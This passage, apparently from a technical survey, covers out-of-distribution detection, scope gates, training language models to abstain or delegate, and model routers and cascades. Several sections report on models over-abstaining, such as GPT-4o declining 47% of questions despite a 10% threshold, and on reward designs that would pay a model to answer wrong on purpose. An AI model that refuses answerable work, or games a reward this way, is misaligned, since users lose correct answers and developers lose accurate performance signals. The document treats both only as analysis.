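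They prove that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10. Unfamiliar inputs lie between 0 and 5 in one case, and between 5 and 10 in another. The training examples look the same in both cases, so they give no information about which case applies. Flagging low numbers gives an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case, the best possible there, and 0.25 in the second. The two AUROCs add up to 1 for any detector, because an equal mixture of the two kinds of unfamiliar input looks exactly like the familiar data. No detector can therefore come close to 0.75 in both cases.

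Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they never overlap with familiar ones. When there is no overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a basic type in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector could then, in principle, memorize every familiar input. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to memorize in practice.

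Fang and colleagues also find favourable cases, such as images whose content and style clearly differ from those in the reference set. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different methods. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same amount of data must be enough for every case in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary by case. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. However, an operator who doesn't know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

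### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

The theory leaves open how well existing detectors work on ordinary data. Li and colleagues argue that most of them have a basic flaw, because they measure something other than whether an input came from a different source. Maximum class probability and energy reflect a classifier's uncertainty about which of its labels applies, while Mahalanobis distance reflects how far an input's embedding is from those seen in training.

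In one of their experiments, a classifier learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting dogs. The classification task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the dog and cat embeddings almost completely overlapped. Uncertainty can also make familiar inputs seem unfamiliar. A photograph of several objects may fit more than one label, so a classifier is rightly unsure about it even though it comes from the training collection. When familiar images were of this kind, the AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar ones was only around 0.6.

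A language classifier trained on pairs of sentences from MultiNLI did even worse. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But both datasets pose the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the classifier may well have answered many of the SNLI pairs correctly. Failing to detect unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't necessarily mean accepting inputs that the model handles badly.

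Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings to see how much information the embeddings contained. Even with a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on difficult images, and the standard scores did worse. Estimating how unsure a model is about its own parameters doesn't solve the problem, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even if unfamiliar inputs still exist. Training a classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers helped it detect many new kinds of object, but lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects with an altered appearance.

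Some poor results may come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Results also depend on the combination of detector and model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and attributed more than 20% of the variation in detection performance to such combinations. It also found that greater accuracy on familiar data did not reliably improve detection.

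Detection can still be useful for a narrow system, even if the critique is right about the general problem. AP-OOD caught more than 95% of unfamiliar articles for a model with one task and one source of news. *Lightweight KB-Aligned OOD Detection for Safe RAG* (2025) tested detectors for systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents. Across 16 subjects, including chess, cookery, finance and law, a simple classifier averaged 95% accuracy at recognizing whether a question belonged to the subject, with a low of 90% for law. Both kinds of system had a purpose defined in advance, which made it possible to say which inputs fell outside it.

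### Declaring a scope

If an operator lists the tasks a system should accept, the detector only has to determine whether a request matches one of them, rather than infer what is normal from an enormous training set. People can also check its decisions. Customer-service assistants have long worked this way. A classifier assigns each message to an intent, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card, or marks it as out of scope.

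*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for such systems, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope messages written in a similar style. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Collecting out-of-scope messages was difficult, since only about 69% of those that people wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

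Larson and colleagues compared three ways to detect out-of-scope inputs. The first adds "out of scope" as a 151st class, the second rejects inputs whose highest class probability is below a threshold, and the third uses a separate classifier to decide whether an input is in scope before the main one runs. The table gives the results for BERT, the model that recognized intents best.

| Gate | Out-of-scope training examples | Accuracy on in-scope messages | Out-of-scope messages caught |
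|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate classifier | 250, plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The open-source platform Rasa caught the most out-of-scope messages of any model, 66%, but was less accurate on in-scope messages. These classifiers are old, and a current language model with a written description of the scope would probably do much better. More examples of real out-of-scope messages helped a great deal, but thousands of Wikipedia sentences did not help BERT catch more of them, presumably because customers' messages don't resemble encyclopedia text.

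Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with images. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. An "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble what the system will receive. An operator with a narrow service can collect such examples from its own records, but the developer of a self-driving car can't anticipate everything that might appear on a road.

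A scope can also cover a broad range of requests. Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 ordinary prompts as a reference set for chat models and flagged inputs that differed from it as potentially harmful. This helps with refusal but does little for abstention, because ordinary prompts include many that a model will answer wrongly.

The same weakness affects narrow scopes. A bank's assistant would rightly accept a request to compare the total cost of two mortgages, but might then get the arithmetic wrong. If the BERT gate with 250 examples received 900 in-scope messages and 100 out-of-scope ones, it would let through about 41 of the out-of-scope messages and misclassify about 30 of the in-scope ones. A better scope detector alone would not reveal those 30 errors, because the messages are in scope. Even when a message's intent is classified correctly, the assistant may still carry out the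 request incorrectly.

The operator should therefore base the scope on tests of what the system does well, and not just on the subjects they want to cover. They can then apply a confidence threshold to the requests that pass the gate. The gate also makes the threshold more reliable, because it keeps those requests closer to the checked examples used to set the threshold.

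## Training a model to decline or delegate

A developer can train a model to decline a question or delegate it to a stronger system, instead of using external scope gates and confidence thresholds to determine whether to use its answer. This training has to overcome an incentive to guess, which comes from how most tests score language models.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmarks reward guessing over declining. Most award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, even when the model is picking one birthday out of 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues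 checked graded this way.

Training can create the same incentive directly. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. Declining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model gains nothing by it.

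Even if its training text contains no errors, a model will still tend to guess at facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because it can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but not if that training rewards guessing.

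The remedy they propose is to penalize mistakes. Suppose test designers want an answer only when the chance of being right is above $t$. They can deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while still giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists it as 2, apparently a misprint). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, declining costs 1 point and a mistake costs 4, so the threshold is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

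Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. They want this done in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few separate tests for made-up answers would do little to discourage guessing while most other benchmarks still rewarded it.

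### Do models follow a stated penalty?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that made-up answers are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Wei Xing replied in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that frequent abstention would harm the user experience. Under the scoring rule, a service whose users always want an answer can address this concern by setting $t$ to 0. But the rule can serve different users only if models respond to the threshold in their instructions.

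Existing models mostly don't decline or delegate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on questions including school mathematics and graduate science. Even when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that the models should have declined most questions, they answered almost all of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models largely ignored penalties in the prompt.

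Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The models were responding to the wording and ignoring the number, since with that line in place they declined very slightly less often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

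A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer along with a stated probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037, so poor self-estimates were evidently not their only problem.

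Larger models may do somewhat better. According to Moon, four leading models in a later study by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored worse than if it had declined every question. These results mean that an operator can't set how cautious most existing models are by writing a threshold into the prompt. They don't refute the original proposal, which aims to change how developers train future models.

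### Questions with missing information

Models might learn to decline as a side effect of becoming larger or better at reasoning. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, of six kinds:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
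- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events too recent for the model's training data
- questions whose answer depends on personal opinion
- questions that leave out necessary background
- questions that leave the user's intention unclear

For example, someone might ask how much medicine to give a dog, giving the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions of this type by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

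Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall as the version with 8 billion. Reasoning training made abstention worse, by an average of 24% in two reasoning models compared with the ordinary models they were built from. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. In their reasoning, the models often expressed doubt or invented the missing details before giving a definite answer.

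The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, but other evidence in the study fits the incentive to guess. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released copies saved after each training stage. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages and fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Still, reasoning may not always reduce abstention. Varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results, and in a later test of choosing which tasks to attempt, extended reasoning helped models skip unanswerable items. Some current models also guess rarely, which shows that greater ability doesn't have to come with more guessing.

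AbstentionBench provides little evidence about competence, measured as a success rate, because almost nobody could answer its questions as posed. Even a vet would need to know the dog's weight. The exception is questions about recent events, which a person with a newspaper could look up. A model with a low score answers without the information it needs, and may well answer hard questions too readily. But a high score wouldn't show that a model can recognize answerable questions it is likely to get wrong, which Wagner found to be a separate skill.

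A prompt describing when to abstain improved recall without causing many unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it teaches a model to reason about uncertainty.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own failures

To teach a model its limits, a developer needs examples of what that particular model gets wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach, used in methods such as R-Tuning. The developer asks the model many questions with known answers and labels those beyond its knowledge "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to answer some questions correctly and say "I don't know" to the others.

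Collecting these labels is expensive, and they describe the model only as it was before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning damages the model's ability, the model will learn to attempt questions it can no longer answer. Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels by grading the responses the model gives as it changes.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

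$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q = p$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model can't gain by giving one.

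Not every penalty for poor calibration has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, then earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. A model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

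Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to vary the amount of evidence the model had. The table compares the new reward with an ordinary reward for right answers, on HotpotQA and on six other question sets that the model was not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
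|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA equaled its error rate and its AUROC was no better than chance, as one would expect if it claimed near-certainty every time. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other tests calibration improved, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 points, which is too large a gap for setting a confidence threshold without checked examples.

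The reward improved calibration more than discrimination. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the ordinary model's answer tokens was badly calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the trained confidence. A model trained this way still answers every question, so an operator has to decide how much confidence is enough to accept an answer.

### One model for many thresholds

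A developer can also train a model to decide whether to answer by using the penalty rule as the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a separate model for each penalty, and the resulting models differed in how cautious they were. A company whose products call for different levels of caution might need several such models.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a single model that adjusts to any threshold in the prompt. One version of the training used randomly chosen thresholds with matching penalties, but the model learned to behave almost the same at all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO.

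For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, which earn 0. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake earns −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake earns −9, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. In both cases the algorithm assigns −1 to the mistakes and +1 to the abstentions, so the larger penalty has no effect in this group.

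The size of the penalty can affect training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but large penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by $1-t$ keeps the penalty below 1 without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They introduced this scaling gradually, so that the model first received a strong signal about the thresholds and then trained more stably.

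Raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decline more questions, from about 19% to 49% averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Moon had less success with a different way of training a 7-billion-parameter model on stated thresholds, since the model did not consistently follow thresholds that were absent from its training.

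### Capability Self-Assessment

A model that can pass a question to a stronger system should ideally decide before spending time on an answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train a model to choose between solving a question itself and delegating it. The training has three steps:

1. The original model attempts each question five times. A mathematics question gets the label "solve" if at least one attempt is right. A multiple-choice science question needs three right attempts, because guessing is easier there. All other questions get the label "delegate".
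2. The model reads a question, writes a short rationale and chooses whether to solve or delegate, without attempting an answer.
3. It earns +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO makes successful choices more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The labeling rule for mathematics is generous, because a question gets the label "solve" if the model answers it correctly at least once in five attempts. A question that the model solves on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of getting that label. The model may therefore choose to solve questions that it would probably get wrong on a single attempt, and an operator who allows only one attempt would need stricter labels.

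Yang and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on the same labels, in some versions with a rationale written by the model itself or by a stronger one. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for solving and delegating. Each F1 score combines the share of times the model made that decision correctly with the share of questions calling for that decision on which the model made it. A model that can solve 80 of 100 questions and attempts all of them has an F1 of 0.89 for solving and 0 for delegating, so its macro F1 is 0.44. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics.

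| Training | Macro F1 | Problem-solving ability retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13% |
| Supervised, with the model's own rationale | 0.65 | 95% |
| Supervised, with a stronger model's rationale | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Training on the decision alone destroyed most of the model's ability to solve problems. Many questions labelled "solve" were now too hard for it, so it would have chosen badly even if it had reproduced every label. Yang and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the test questions five more times and judged its choices against the new results. Reinforcement learning barely changed which questions the model could solve. Across eight tests, 4.5% of the labels changed, slightly less than the 5.4% expected from random variation alone.

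Supervised training did better when it included measures to protect the model's ability, such as mixing in ordinary problems. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the best supervised version with these measures reached a macro F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning and 0.71 for a probe that left the model unchanged. But reinforcement learning wasn't always clearly better. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on science, it scored 0.57, below the 0.61 from supervised training with the model's own rationale.

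The method also compared well with confidence signals that require an answer first. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics questions, agreement among five answers had a macro F1 of 0.78 and semantic entropy had 0.75. Self-assessment reached 0.80 without attempting a solution, using about 151 tokens per question. The gain in F1 is small, but skipping the attempt could save a lot of computation on problems that need long reasoning.

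Models earn part of the score by recognizing hard types of question. The mathematics test mixed easy school problems with difficult competition problems. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each source, so that the model still delegated the same share of competition problems, but at random. Macro F1 fell by only 3 to 10 points. For requests of similar difficulty, the benefit of self-assessment is therefore likely to be much smaller than the rise from 0.51 to 0.80.

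A test on a new subject gives better evidence that the choices reflect the particular model. The researchers took policies trained on mathematics or science, tested them on 722 programming problems, and compared their choices with the success rates of the model itself and of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The correlation between a model's choices and its own success was 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's results, while the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the model's own results. The correlations are modest, but they show that the models had learned something about their own abilities that carried over to programming.

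### Trained abstention and thresholds at equal coverage

Training a model to decline is worthwhile only if it works better than having an ordinary model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. The two methods are hard to compare because they usually answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers.

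An October 2026 study measured what share of questions each model answered after being trained to abstain. It then took the model from before that training and set a threshold on a probe's confidence score so that this model answered the same share. The study also applied the threshold to a version of this model trained only to give more right answers. The table shows error rates among the answered questions, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL and UCPO both use reinforcement learning. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake, while UCPO adjusts its rewards during training.

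| Abstention training | Error rate with this training | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after training for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

A plain threshold beat R-Tuning and UCPO without any change to the model. TruthRL beat the threshold by 4.5 points, but this advantage disappeared once the model using the threshold was also trained for accuracy.

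To explain this, Zhang and colleagues separated two ways of reducing errors. If $E$ is the number of questions that the original model gets wrong, then

$$\text{errors left} = E - \text{net errors corrected} - \text{errors withheld}$$

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a system declines 30 questions, including 27 of those 40. The 70 questions it answers then include 13 errors, a rate of 19%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the rate falls to 13%, although the system is no better at choosing what to decline.

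TruthRL's advantage was of this kind. It improved the model's answers, but its choices about when to abstain were no better than those of a good external signal, a threshold based on semantic entropy. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold.

The combination of accuracy training and a threshold was only slightly better than TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL, it had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average, and the whole advantage came from one of the three models. Its main practical benefit is that the operator can change the threshold at any time. The three versions of TruthRL gave different rewards for abstaining, which in theory should have made them answer only when their chance of success was above 25%, 50% or 75%. But in eight of nine cases, the share of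 questions they answered varied by less than five points. TruthRL also uses GRPO, so the normalization problem that He and colleagues identified may partly explain why the share varied so little.

The comparison did not include He and colleagues' adjustable model or Capability Self-Assessment, and it covered only short factual questions. External thresholds can also work poorly when the questions change. Moon adjusted a model's probability of "True" using one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to another set. This worked worse than offering the model the reply "I abstain". For factual questions, a developer with checked examples of the right kind should try accuracy training and a threshold first, and use the result as the baseline for any abstention training.

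### The cost of declining too often

A model that is too cautious also withholds answers that would have been right. The least accurate model in Moon's study got 35% of questions right when it had to answer. If it declined 91% of them, it would lose at least 26 right answers per 100 questions and avoid at most 65 wrong ones. This would be worthwhile if the penalty were 3 points per mistake. At a confidence threshold of 10%, however, the penalty is only a ninth of a point, so the model would give up at least 26 points to avoid losing at most about 7. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even though the stated threshold was 10%.

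Developers can adjust this balance during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" and found that the size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards could reduce mistakes considerably without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests that future training should also penalize unnecessary abstention where appropriate. To apply such a penalty, the developer has to make the model answer the question and check whether it would have been right.

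Caution does less harm when a model delegates a question instead of declining it, because the user still gets an answer and an unnecessary delegation only adds a call to a larger model. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen3-4B got 69% of questions right by itself, and a much larger model got 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose which questions to pass on, the two models together got 80%, compared with 72% when it passed on the same number at random.

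## Routers and cascades that choose who answers

Qwen3-4B itself chose to pass hard mathematics questions to a larger model. Many companies leave that choice to separate software, which also works with models they can't retrain. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A router reads a request and uses forecasts of success to pick one model before any answer exists. A cascade starts with a small model and moves to a stronger one only if the first answer seems inadequate, based on confidence measured from that answer.

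### How a router picks a model

A router usually relies on an assessor that covers every candidate model. It handles a new request in three steps:

1. Estimate each model's chance of success from the text of the request.
2. Subtract a weighted cost from each estimate.
3. Send the request to the model with the highest result.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, describe the goal of routing in these terms, as quality minus weighted cost. For a single choice, the rule is

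$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \left(\hat{p}_m - \lambda c_m\right)$$

where $\hat{p}_m$ is the estimated chance that model $m$ succeeds, $c_m$ is its cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. With costs in dollars and $\lambda = 2$, the operator is willing to pay 50 cents for one more right answer. The table applies this weight to a small model that costs \$0.01 per request and a large one that costs \$0.10.

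| Request | Small model's chance | Large model's chance | Small model's value | Large model's value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert miles to kilometres | 95% | 97% | 0.93 | 0.77 | Small |
| Find a bug in a program | 40% | 85% | 0.38 | 0.65 | Large |
| Identify a rare plant from a vague description | 5% | 15% | 0.03 | −0.05 | Small |

The plant question goes to the small model, which will almost certainly get it wrong. The rule compares the models only with each other, so it always picks one of them.

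RouteLLM, an early and influential router from 2024, chooses between one strong and one weak model. As Moslem and Kelleher describe it, it learns from people's votes on pairs of answers to estimate the chance that the strong model's answer would win. Adding comparisons judged by a language model improved it substantially. Other routers are much simpler. A nearest-neighbour router finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

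The model with the lowest list price isn't always the cheapest to use. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router for requests in which a model must call a tool with exactly the right arguments. Of their eight models, Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price, but it cost 23% more per request than GPT-5-nano because it used more tokens. Their router therefore uses each model's average cost on past requests instead of its list price.

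Running all eight models on about 99,000 requests to collect training data cost around \$2,300. The router saved \$3,875 per million requests compared with always using the most accurate model, so it recovered that cost after about 600,000 requests. Changing the set of models requires retraining the router.

### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

Routing reached a mass audience in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on measured correctness, people's preferences between responses, and cases where users switched models themselves.

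Preferences and switches partly measure how satisfied people are. In the consulting experiment, graders preferred recommendations written with GPT-4 even when those recommendations were wrong. A router that learns from such judgments may keep sending a type of question to the weaker model because that model's wrong answers read well.

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing debut. The router did change which models people used. The Decoder reports that the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Evidently few people had been choosing reasoning models by hand.

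In December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan, but kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and both explanations could be true.

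OpenAI had planned from the start to combine the fast and reasoning models, and it later used GPT-5.6 Sol for both kinds of answer on those two plans. With GPT-6, users choose how much ChatGPT thinks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. When GPT-6 arrived in October 2026, OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Sol to most paid plans and the smaller GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A person who gets a poor answer from such a service can't easily tell whether the question was too hard for every available model or only for the one the company's rules selected.

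### A cascade, request by request

In a cascade, the small model answers every request and a checker scores each answer. The user receives answers that score above a threshold, and the other requests go to a larger model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, with showing that this can reduce costs. The checker can use any signal measured from an answer, such as token probability or agreement among samples.

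Suppose the small model costs \$0.01 per request and answers 700 of 1,000 requests correctly. The checker accepts 630 of its right answers and 90 of its wrong ones. The other 280 requests go to the large model, which costs \$0.10 per request and answers 210 of them correctly.

| Who supplies the final answer | Requests | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 720 | 630 | 90 |
| Large model | 280 | 210 | 70 |
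| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |

The small model's calls cost \$10 and the large model's cost \$28, so the cascade gets 84% right for \$38, not counting the checker. The large model alone would get 90% right for \$100.

The 90 wrong answers that the checker accepted never reach the large model. Replacing the large model with a flawless one would therefore correct only the 70 errors in the second stage, raising accuracy to 91%. Correcting the other 90 requires a better small model or a better checker.

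The whole difference in accuracy between the cascade and the large model alone also comes from those accepted answers. The large model alone would get 900 requests right, made up of the same 210 at the second stage and 690 of the 720 that the cascade left to the small model. The small model got 60 fewer of those 720 right. In selective prediction terms, the first stage has a coverage of 72% and a selective risk of 12.5%.

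A perfect checker would accept all 700 right answers and send the 300 wrong ones to the large model, at a total cost of \$40. The cascade would be at least as accurate as the large model alone, because it would be right whenever either model was. Real checkers have the weaknesses of the signals they use, so a checker based on agreement will accept errors that the small model repeats in every sample.

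The cascade saves \$62 but produces 60 more wrong answers, so it is worthwhile only if each extra error costs less than about \$1.03. That may be true for a film recommendation service. At the \$50 per error used in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the extra errors would cost \$3,000.

A cascade also makes people wait for two models on the requests it passes to a stronger model. Agarwal and colleagues rejected the design as too slow because their router has to act within 20 milliseconds at every turn of an agent's work. A router avoids the wasted first attempt, but has to choose without seeing how any model handles the task.

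### How close routers come to the best choice

A good router should beat the simplest alternative, sending everything to the best single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten routing systems on 21 datasets with 33 models. One part of the study used 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies from that part.

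| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
| Oracle that picks a successful model for each question, if there is one | 91.6% |

The four leading routers used quite different methods but finished within two points of each other, and the best of them beat the best single model by only four points. None did as well as choosing one model for each dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what the routers learned may be coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from programming.

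The routers did especially badly on questions that few models could answer. On questions that at most three of the twenty models got right, two of the leading routers had accuracies of 24.6% and 23.2%. This was better than choosing a model at random, which would have been right at most 15% of the time, but the routers still usually failed to pick a model that would have answered correctly.

The other part of the study used 13 leading models of the time, whose prices varied widely. The best routers improved accuracy by up to 4% relative to the best single model, GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. FrugalGPT and some others struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5 in relative terms. OpenRouter chose from its own list of models, which the researchers couldn't change, so this result doesn't isolate the quality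 of its routing.

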